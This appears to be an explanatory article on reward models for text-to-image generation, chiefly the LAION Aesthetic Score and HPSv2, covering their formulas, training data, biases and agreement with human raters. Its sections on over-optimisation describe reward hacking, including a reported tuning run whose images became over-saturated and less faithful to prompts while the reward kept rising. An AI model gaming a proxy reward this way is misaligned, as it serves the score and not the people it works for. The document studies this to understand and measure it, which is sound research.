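# Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and pairwise preference models as rewards for text-to-image models, and how they are over-optimised

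## Text-to-image models, reward models and over-optimisation

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Much of the research on tuning these models uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022) and SDXL (2023). Neither is a leading model any longer, but researchers still use them because anyone can download and alter their weights. Developers who tune or steer a text-to-image model usually want pictures that people will like, but they cannot show every picture to a person. They therefore use a second program, a reward model, which takes an image, with or without its prompt, and produces a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Raising that score often improves the images at first, but past some point the images get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

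### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL are both latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training rests on a simple exercise: take a real image, mix in random noise, and have a neural network guess the noise. A step number t, between 1 and some maximum (1,000 in SDXL), fixes how much noise goes in. The training loss is the average squared error of the guess:

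L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise that went in, ε̂ the network's guess, zₜ the noisy image and c the prompt.

The word "latent" is used because the noising and denoising take place on compressed versions of images rather than on pixels. Rombach and colleagues report that the most powerful pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time to train. To reduce this, they first trained an encoder network, which compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers (the latent), and a decoder network, which turns the array back into an image. In SDXL, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels corresponds to a latent of 128 by 128. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network (a UNet) bring a weighted mixture of those vectors into each part of the latent.

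Generation runs the exercise backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats one small operation, typically a few dozen times. In the DDIM sampler, which Song and colleagues published in 2021, each step estimates the clean latent and then puts back a smaller dose of noise:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − σₜ ε̂) / √αₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ ẑ₀ + σₜ₋₁ ε̂

αₜ measures how much of the clean latent remains at step t, and σₜ = √(1 − αₜ) measures the noise. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. DDIM adds no fresh randomness between steps, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture. This makes it convenient to compare a model before and after tuning.

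### Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL

Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, kept this design and enlarged it. The main differences are these:

| | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| UNet parameters | 860 million | 2.6 billion |
| Text encoders | CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| Length of each text vector | 768 | 2,048 |
| Usual image size | 512 × 512 | about 1024 × 1024, in several shapes |
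| Second-stage model | none | optional refiner |

Random cropping during training caused earlier models to produce cropped subjects, such as a cat with part of its head missing. Podell and colleagues also gave SDXL an input that v1.5 lacks, the crop coordinates of each training image. Users can ask for an uncropped picture by setting these coordinates to zero at generation time.

The refiner is a separate diffusion model that specialises in the last, least noisy denoising steps. It takes SDXL's finished latent, adds a little noise and removes it again, which mostly improves detailed backgrounds and faces. SDXL works without the refiner, and results for SDXL alone may not hold when the two are used together.

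### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual correction is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and according to *Generative Models* (2026) the Stable Diffusion series adopted it. During training, the prompt is now and then replaced by an empty one, so that a single network can guess the noise both with a prompt and without. At every sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler combines the two guesses:

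ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + ω · [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt and ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at ω = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted guess. Above 1 it moves past the prompted guess, further from the unprompted one. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w = ω − 1, so their w = 3 is a guidance scale of 4. Typical values for SDXL are well above 1. Podell and colleagues used 8 for their sample images, and *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate guidance methods, used 5.5 as its standard setting.

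A higher scale w brings the image closer to the prompt and reduces variety. Ho and Salimans measured this on models that generate images of 128 by 128 pixels, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet with class labels in place of prompts. As w increased from 0 to 4, the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier can label the images with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is low when the generated images as a group resemble the real ones, improved from 7.3 to 2.4 at w = 0.3 and then worsened to 21.5 at w = 4.

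Ho and Salimans also noticed that their strongly guided samples had saturated (intense) colours. *Guidance Matters* reports that SDXL produces over-saturated images with visible flaws at high guidance scales, even though several reward models still give such images higher scores.

### CLIP, and why anyone needs a reward model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on a very large set of captioned pictures pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To measure how well an image u fits a text v, one takes the cosine similarity of their vectors:

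cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors. Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, and SDXL uses it as one of its two text encoders. Many reward models, including the Aesthetic Score and HPSv2, start from CLIP's image encoder, with or without the text encoder.

CLIP similarity alone is a poor guide to what people like, because it measures how well an image matches its prompt, and an ugly picture of an astronaut on a horse can match as well as an attractive one. The diffusion model's training loss is no better for this purpose, since it has no term for aesthetic quality. It weights a blurred holiday snapshot and a prize-winning photograph equally, and a network that predicted noise perfectly would reproduce its training collection, including the blurred snapshots.

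FID and CLIP similarity, the other automatic measures of the time, had a similar weakness. Podell and colleagues asked people to choose their favourite among images from four models, and neither measure reflected their preferences. SDXL with its refiner won 48.4% of the choices, SDXL alone 36.9%, Stable Diffusion v1.5 7.9% and version 2.1 6.7%.

Human choices contain information that the cheap measures miss, but they are slow and costly to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, say this expense is why nobody had carefully measured over-optimisation before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, evaluated their models on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, which gave slightly over a million items to score. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score that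 many items.

### What over-optimisation is

A reward model is a proxy that agrees only roughly with human judgement, and it is most reliable on images like those in its training data. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the reward after the images have started to get worse by human judgement. Many papers call this reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If people like the new images less than the reward predicts but still more than the old ones, this does not count as over-optimisation.

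The distinction matters because the two have different causes. Suppose that the reward equals the true value of an image plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true value then rises, on average, by a fixed fraction of any rise in the reward:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This effect alone never lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues think actual declines happen mainly because optimisation pushes the outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. In their example, which comes from text, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will favour length even at lengths where more words no longer help.

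To say how far is too far, one needs a measure of distance from the base model, which is the model before any reward is applied. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model q and a base model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = E over x from q of [ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If tuning cut out half of the base model's outputs and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

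### The curve from language models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from a 2022 study of language models by Gao and colleagues. In place of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

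They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With d = √KL, the gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. A little calculus gives the shape. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance (four times the KL) the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain runs out at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The second formula probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out themselves.

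For best-of-n no one has to estimate the KL from samples, because the literature has a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because of the logarithm, distance grows slowly with n, and going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 only raises it from about 6 to about 10. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up at 60,000, which is better evidence for the curve than a fit made after the fact.

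*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, however, that the KL formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For a model that outputs only heads or tails, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 no matter how large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the n samples. Images generated from random noise should meet that condition, and Beirami and colleagues note that later work extended the bound to diffusion models.

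Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable gain. A more basic limitation is that their "ground truth" was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not show where that model's scores differed from human preferences.

Later work on language models has mostly confirmed the shape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. In their account the achievable gain grows roughly like

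√min(ln M, KL)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Early on the distance from the base model is the limit, and after that the data are. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the truth, and the formula fitted the peak gains closely. For their smallest reward models ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness of the growth. A 500-fold increase in data raises √ln M by only 40%. A developer with more comparisons can push further before the gains stop, but not much further.

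These results are all about text. It is reasonable to expect a rise and a fall for images too, but the constants and the position of the peak will not carry over.

### An image run that goes too far

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator outside the Stable Diffusion family, with a Human Preference Score (the family that includes HPSv2) as the only reward. The reward rose, as did the Aesthetic Score, which was not used in training, but separate measures of whether the right objects were present and matched the prompt clearly fell. They planned about 3,000 training steps but plotted only the first 1,200 of this run because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

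Their evidence, from other programs' scores and their own inspection of the images, is mixed. On WISE, a benchmark that scores images for consistency, realism and aesthetics, the tuned model still beat the base model on all three, with realism at 0.45 against 0.36. But its images had drifted towards vivid backgrounds and striking colours. Many were over-saturated and unrealistic, with objects that were misplaced or looked wrong.

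## What the Aesthetic Score measures

The Aesthetic Score comes from a small program called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, built it to pick attractive pictures out of a collection of billions and announced it in August 2022. The program is simple enough to write out in full, and much of its behaviour as a reward follows from its formula and the ratings used to train it.

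### From image to number

The program first shrinks and crops the image to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of CLIP ViT-L/14. An SDXL image has about 21 times as many pixels, so fine texture and small flaws can be lost before scoring. CLIP's image encoder then turns the image into a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, which the program scales to length 1. Finally, a small network, the head, turns the embedding into a single score.

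*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* contains the code of the head. It is part of IQA-PyTorch, a public library that loads LAION's released weights. The head has five layers, which output 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 number. Most networks have a non-linear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In this code, the ReLU lines are commented out, so they don't run. The only other operation is dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training and does nothing during scoring. A second copy of the head, *aesthetic scorer*, has the same five layers and also lacks ReLU.

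These layer sizes give a total of 927,969 parameters. This agrees with the 928,000 that Hugging Face user ttj lists for a copy of the weights in *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*.

### Five layers that amount to one

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector c. Two of them in a row give

W₂(W₁e + c₁) + c₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂c₁ + c₂)

which is again one matrix and one added vector. Repeating the step for all five layers gives

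score = w · e + b

w = (W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁)ᵀ

b = W₅W₄W₃W₂c₁ + W₅W₄W₃c₂ + W₅W₄c₃ + W₅c₄ + c₅

The final layer has a single output, so w is a vector of 768 numbers and b is one number. These 769 numbers give the same score as the full 927,969 parameters. The extra layers may have affected training, but they cannot represent anything that a single layer could not.

Because e has length 1, the score also equals

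b + ‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the embedding and w. This is the CLIP similarity of the previous section, rescaled, with one fixed vector in the place of the prompt's vector. The prompt itself plays no part. An excellent picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cathedral.

The formula also limits the score to between b − ‖w‖ and b + ‖w‖. The highest score an image can reach is probably below b + ‖w‖, because there may be no image whose embedding points exactly along w. The familiar range of 1 to 10 comes from the rating scale, not the formula. According to *Image Aesthetic Predictor Demo*, the output lies between 0 and 10, but the head's code does not enforce this.

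For anyone who wants to raise the score, the direction matters more than the ceiling. If u is the embedding before normalisation, the score rises fastest in the direction

(w − (w · e) e) / ‖u‖

For a normalised image embedding, the Aesthetic Score rises fastest along the part of the score's weight vector w that is perpendicular to the embedding. Images of a cat and a castle start with different embeddings, but optimising the score moves both towards w, and the score has no term that keeps the cat's embedding near those of other cats.

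The score is linear in the embedding but not in the pixels, because CLIP's encoder is a deep non-linear network. If the encoder gives "a blurred waterfall" its own direction, the head can reward blur there and penalise it in portraits, but it cannot learn such an exception by itself.

### The ratings behind the score

The idea of a single "aesthetic" direction in CLIP's embedding space is older than LAION's predictor. In December 2021, the Twitter user RiversHaveWings (2021) described fitting a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to the average ratings of photographs. This gave a direction that could be used to make generated images more attractive. LAION's first predictor, V1, was also a linear model. Schuhmann (2022) says in *LAION-Aesthetics* that he and his colleagues trained it on only 5,000 rated images.

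For V2 they combined three datasets. Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) contains photographs from DPChallenge, an online photography contest. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) contains AI-generated images, and LAION-Logos was meant to teach the predictor about pictures with lettering in them. Schuhmann gives their sizes as 250,000 photographs, 176,000 pairs of an image and a rating, and 15,000 logos. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, went through the datasets themselves and found these numbers:

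| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | contest participants | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |

The two counts for SAC are compatible because some images have more than one rating. The two counts for the logos conflict, and Taylor and colleagues found almost no documentation that might explain the difference.

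The table also shows that the target for a typical photograph was the average of about 200 votes, while the target for a typical generated image was one person's rating. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in SAC, the part of the data most like a text-to-image model's output.

Schuhmann describes the predictor as forecasting people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" That description fits the SAC and logo ratings, but Taylor and colleagues point out that AVA's voters judged how good a photograph was as an entry in a themed contest. Their votes are comparable only within a theme, and AVA's creators had already noticed that contests on unpleasant themes such as fear drew lower scores. A predictor trained on the raw averages may therefore give a gloomy picture a lower score because of its mood.

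Schuhmann and his colleagues chose the linear head by taste. They also trained networks with ReLU, some of which had slightly lower error on the ratings. They then ranked the images of LAION-5B, their web collection, with each candidate and kept the linear one because its top-ranked images looked best to them. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found, Schuhmann gives his "subjective taste" as the reason for including each dataset exactly once. Relying on taste was a reasonable way to build a filter, which only has to select pictures that look good, but it gives little evidence of how the score behaves on images optimised to raise it.

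### Filtering the training data

The predictor's first job was to sort the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions. Schuhmann lists six overlapping subsets, and dividing their sizes by 2.37 billion gives the shares in the last column:

| Minimum score | Images | Share of English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | about 1 in 2 |
| 4.75 | 939 million | about 2 in 5 |
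| 5 | 600 million | about 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 12 million | about 1 in 200 |
| 6.25 | 3 million | about 1 in 800 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | about 1 in 3,800 |

Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on the subset with scores of 5 and above, so the score shaped these models before anyone used it as a reward. Stable Diffusion v1.5 learned mainly from those images, and tuning it on the Aesthetic Score applies the same preference a second time. A high score before tuning is partly a result of the filter, so it is weak evidence that people like the model's images.

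For SDXL the history is less clear, because Podell and colleagues say only that they pretrained it on an internal dataset.

### The refiner's aesthetic input

SDXL's optional refiner takes an aesthetic score as an input. In *sd xl refiner*, a copy of the refiner's configuration file, the score is converted to a vector of 256 numbers and combined with similar vectors for the original image size and the crop position. During training, such an input gives the network an estimate of each example's quality, and at generation time the user can set it to a high value. Podell and colleagues describe the size and crop inputs but not this one. They also do not name the program that produced the scores, but it was probably LAION's predictor.

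Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, the documentation for the widely used diffusers library, gives two default values. The prompted guess receives a score of 6 and the unprompted guess receives 2.5. Put into the formula for classifier-free guidance, this becomes

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅, 2.5) + ω · [ε̂(zₜ, c, 6) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅, 2.5)]

Guidance in the refiner thus also moves the image away from whatever the network associates with a score of 2.5. ComfyUI, another popular program for running these models, recommends a score of 7.5 for the refiner instead of 6. Very few web images score that high on LAION's scale, so the refiner may have been trained on few of them.

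If the refiner learned from LAION's scores, part of any rise in the Aesthetic Score when the refiner is switched on comes from its aesthetic input. Anyone who tunes SDXL on this score should therefore measure the results with the refiner off, or at least keep that input fixed.

### Whose taste

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or more. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and 55 of the 177 were by two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige. None came from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

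Taylor and colleagues read this as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but judging from their figures, the type of object seems to explain a good deal of it. The median score for European sculpture and decorative arts was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, while European paintings had a median of 5.73. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of single objects, wherever the objects come from, and Taylor and colleagues accept that a tendency to score flat, figurative pictures highly may be part of the explanation. Either way, a filter based on the score would remove most of the non-Western art.

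WikiArt avoids this problem because it consists mostly of paintings. The differences there are large:

| WikiArt category | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 47% |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 40% |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 35% |
| Illustrations | 5.36 | 7% |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% |

The highest-scoring artists were Edouard Cortès (median 7.09) and Antoine Blanchard (6.94), who both painted French city scenes. Picasso had a median of 5.51, Warhol 5.22 and Dalí 5.17. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism. That seems too narrow, since Impressionist paintings scored as high as Realist ones (5.89 and 5.87) and woodblock prints hardly resemble photographs. A preference for recognisable, conventional scenes fits the scores better.

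They also looked at which words appear in the captions of LAION's own images that scored 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(word) · P(score ≥ 6.5))]

A value above zero means the word and a high score occur together more often than expected by chance. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions. Captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

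Taylor and colleagues counted words in captions and did not compare matched portraits, so their result does not establish that images of women score higher than images of men. Captions that mention women may more often belong to posed photographs or art prints, which would score well whoever was in them. About 52% of the high-scoring set came from 25 websites, many of them places where artists and photographers show or sell their work, so the captioning habits of a few sites could also affect the result. Running the predictor on otherwise similar pictures of men and women would show whether it scores women higher.

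Most of the training images are contest photographs, and most of the people who rated the generated images were AI enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe. Both facts could explain the score's preferences, but testing this would require retraining the head on different ratings.

### What a score of 5, 6 or 7 means

Among captioned web images, a score of 5 puts an image in the top quarter and a 6 puts it in the top 0.5%. A 7 is rarer still, and only two of the museum's 249,351 images reached it. A score's rank depends heavily on the collection. For painted cityscapes, the median is close to 6.

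A one-point difference in Aesthetic Score is large. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict averages, so its outputs lie closer together than the ratings people give, and the score should not be read as a mark out of ten. One point is about the gap between a typical abstract painting and a typical cityscape on WikiArt, so a text-to-image model could gain a point by replacing abstract compositions with street scenes, without drawing anything better. Comparisons are more informative when both images come from the same prompt and show the same subject in the same style.

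## What HPSv2 measures

HPSv2 predicts which of two images people would choose when both come from the same prompt, whereas the Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate a single image, whatever its prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on a large set of human rankings called the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2). The score's meaning depends largely on which images people ranked and what instructions they received.

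### The images and the people who ranked them

HPD v2 contains 798,090 choices over 433,760 images. (The paper's abstract speaks of 433,760 pairs, but the sizes of the groups show that the figure counts single images.) The training part has 107,515 groups of four images, and one person ranked each group from best to worst. A ranking of four images settles six pairs, which gives 645,090 choices. The test part has 400 groups, and ten people ranked each of them. The remaining images and choices fit a test set in which 300 groups have nine images and 100 groups have ten:

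300 × 9 + 100 × 10 = 3,700 images

10 × (300 × 36 + 100 × 45) = 153,000 choices

The dataset's 798,090 choices make it look larger than it is, because they come from about 111,500 rankings. The six choices from one ranking are not independent opinions, since someone who has put A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Fifty-seven annotators made the rankings, averaging nearly 2,000 each. Only one person ranked each training group, so the training data cannot show whether a choice was a common opinion or a personal one.

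The images come from nine text-to-image models and from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes:

| Source | Images |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 101,869 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 101,869 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 101,869 |
| CogView2 | 73,697 |
| COCO photographs | 28,272 |
| GLIDE (mini), LAFITE, VQGAN+CLIP, VQ-Diffusion, FuseDream | 400 each |

These numbers add up to 409,576, about 24,000 short of the total, perhaps because some images appear in more than one group. The last five models have exactly one image for each test group, so they probably appear only in the test set. If so, HPSv2 was trained only on the photographs and images from four 2022 models. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is closely related to v1.4, so its ordinary output should resemble the training images. SDXL came later and produces larger, more polished pictures, none of which were used to train HPSv2.

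The prompts are COCO captions and prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of what users typed into Stable Diffusion. These users often add style words, as in "a castle on a cliff, highly detailed, 8k, trending on artstation". Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts without these words, so annotators didn't have to decide whether a picture looked "8k". As a result, HPSv2 learned from plainer prompts than many users write, and its scores may be less reliable on prompts full of style words.

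### The annotation rule

Wu's team told annotators to choose the more attractive and less distorted image, even when the other fit the prompt better. If the two looked about equally good, annotators were to choose the one that better matched the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "two dogs on a red sofa". One image shows a single dog on a red sofa, beautifully lit. The other shows two dogs, but the light is flat and one paw is misshapen. The first image wins under this rule, although someone who needs an illustration of two dogs would have to choose the second.

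A text-to-image model tuned on HPSv2 may therefore become less faithful to its prompts without exploiting any error in the reward model. If it drops the second dog and improves the lighting, it does what the annotators would have rewarded. This may partly explain why, in the run by Hong and colleagues described earlier, the Human Preference Score rose while the measures of object presence and prompt match fell. Over-optimisation is also harder to define, because judges who follow the HPD v2 rule and judges who care mainly about the prompt could disagree on whether the images have got worse. Human judges checking a tuned model should be given instructions that fit its intended use.

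The rule also leaves annotators to decide what "attractive" means. If most of them liked strong colours, for example, the score would reflect that taste as well as their dislike of distorted hands.

### From rankings to a score

HPSv2 starts from CLIP ViT-H/14, a larger version of CLIP than the one behind the Aesthetic Score. The score is the CLIP similarity of the prompt p and the image x, divided by a temperature τ:

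s(p, x) = cos(text vector of p, image vector of x) / τ

Unlike plain CLIP, HPSv2 uses encoders fine-tuned so that a high similarity goes with pictures people chose, not merely pictures that fit their captions.

For two images of the same prompt, a softmax turns the scores into a predicted chance that people prefer the first:

P(x₁ over x₂) = exp s(p, x₁) / [exp s(p, x₁) + exp s(p, x₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by the first term shows that only the difference matters:

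P(x₁ over x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(p, x₁) − s(p, x₂)]))

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and the person's choice. If the person chose x₁, the loss for the pair is −ln P(x₁ over x₂). Its slope with respect to the score difference is −(1 − P), so a pair the model gets wrong with 95% confidence has 19 times as much influence as one it gets right with the same confidence.

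Training ran for 4,000 steps and changed only the later layers of CLIP's two encoders. Like the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 takes each image at only 224 by 224 pixels. The image encoder divides it into 256 patches, each covering 64 by 64 pixels of a square SDXL image. A malformed hand in the background may take up less than one patch, so the model can barely detect it, even if it was the reason an annotator rejected the image.

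The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so adding five points to every image for one prompt would leave it unchanged. Training therefore does nothing to put different prompts on a common scale. Wu and colleagues warn users that comparisons only make sense between images for the same prompt. An image of a cat that scores 28 is not necessarily better than an image of a cathedral that scores 27, because captions about cats may score higher. Averages over many prompts are still comparable between two text-to-image models if both used the same prompts, since any offset for a prompt then affects both averages equally.

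### What a gap of one point means

The project's example script prints the plain cosine, such as 0.28. The published tables show it multiplied by 100, as 28. Converting a gap on this scale into a predicted preference requires the temperature.

The training code stores 1/τ as a learned number and caps it at 100 after every step, so τ cannot fall below 0.01. CLIP models usually reach this cap during their original training, and a few thousand further steps are unlikely to have moved it much, so 0.01 is probably close to the value in the released checkpoint. At exactly 0.01, a gap of one published point equals a difference of 1 in s. The predicted chances are then:

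| Gap in published points | Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Because of the cap, these figures are upper limits. If 1/τ were 80, a gap of one point would mean 69% instead of 73%.

For example, if two images for the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" have cosine similarities to the prompt of 0.281 and 0.266, they score 28.1 and 26.6 on the published scale. From the gap of 1.5, the predicted chance that people prefer the first image is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. If this were a training pair, the loss would be 0.20 if the annotator had chosen the first image and 1.70 if they had chosen the second.

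These percentages are HPSv2's predictions, and their accuracy depends on its training. On images unlike any in HPD v2, such as those from a model tuned for thousands of steps, a two-point gap may not mean that 88% of people would prefer the higher-scoring image.

### Reading the benchmark

The project also publishes average scores for 22 text-to-image models on a fixed set of prompts in four styles. The rows for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and for SDXL 0.9, a pre-release version of SDXL used here without its refiner, show how such a table can mislead:

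| Style of prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | SDXL 0.9 | Gap | Chance implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 27.26 | 28.42 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Concept art | 26.61 | 27.63 | 1.02 | 73% |
| Painting | 26.66 | 27.60 | 0.94 | 72% |
| Photo | 27.27 | 27.29 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Average | 26.95 | 27.73 | 0.78 | 69% |

SDXL's higher average HPSv2 score comes entirely from the three illustrated styles. On photographic prompts, the two models score equally.

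Even within one style, the last column is only a rough guide, because each entry is an average over many prompts and the formula applies to one pair at a time. If SDXL led by 3.56 points on half of the prompts and trailed by 2 on the other half, the average gap would again be 0.78. But its predicted chances of winning would be 97% on the first half and 12% on the second, so it would win only about 55% of the comparisons. To predict the win rate, one has to convert each prompt's gap to a probability and then average the probabilities.

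The 22 averages in the benchmark span a narrow range, from 23.55 for GLIDE to 27.86 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. A tuned model that averages 30 on the same prompts is well above the range in which anyone checked HPSv2 against human preferences, though its images aren't necessarily bad.

### How often it agrees with people

Wu and colleagues tested HPSv2 on three sets of human rankings. The first comes from ImageReward, a separate preference project, and the second is the HPD v2 test set. They made the third in the same way as the second, but with images from ten better models, including SDXL 0.9. Accuracy is the share of image pairs that a model puts in the same order as people did, and guessing gives about 50%.

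| | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 test set | Newer test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 57.4% | 76.8% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| HPS (first version) | 61.2% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% | 67.8% |
| A single person | 65.3% | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 66.8% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

HPSv2 does better than a single person on all three sets, though its margin on the first is too small to mean much. The correct answer in the HPD v2 test set is the average ranking of ten annotators, and any one annotator has tastes that differ from the average. A model trained on many people's choices can come closer to that average than most of them do, without being a better judge of pictures than people are.

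The 83.3% figure also comes from a fairly easy test. The HPD v2 test groups mix strong generators with weak ones such as LAFITE and GLIDE (mini), and people tend to agree that a smeared image is worse than a clean one. When all the images come from good models, a single person's agreement drops from 78.1% to 65.4%, and HPSv2's accuracy drops from 83.3% to 73.2%. The lower HPSv2 figure is more relevant to work with SDXL, and means that the model orders roughly one pair in four wrongly. Its accuracy is lower still on preferences that other projects collected. *HPSv3*, which documents a later model in the series, reports 63.8% for HPSv2 on PickScore's test set and 65.3% on the newer HPDv3 data.

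### How much of the score depends on the prompt

The Aesthetic Score doesn't take the prompt as input, yet it reaches 76.8% accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2. Guessing would give 50%, so the Aesthetic Score achieves about 80% of HPSv2's improvement over chance. One explanation is that, under the annotation rule, appearance decides most comparisons. The other is that the images come from both strong and weak generators, and people can often recognise a broken image without knowing the prompt.

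The newer test set helps separate the two explanations. Wu's team describes its annotation as similar to the original set's, so looks should matter about as much, but the newer set leaves out the weak generators. On it, the Aesthetic Score scores only 7.8 points above guessing, while HPSv2 scores 23.2 points above. Most of the Aesthetic Score's success on the original set therefore seems to have come from the easy pairs. HPSv2 has learned something that the Aesthetic Score lacks, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it makes better use of the prompt or judges the quality of generated images better.

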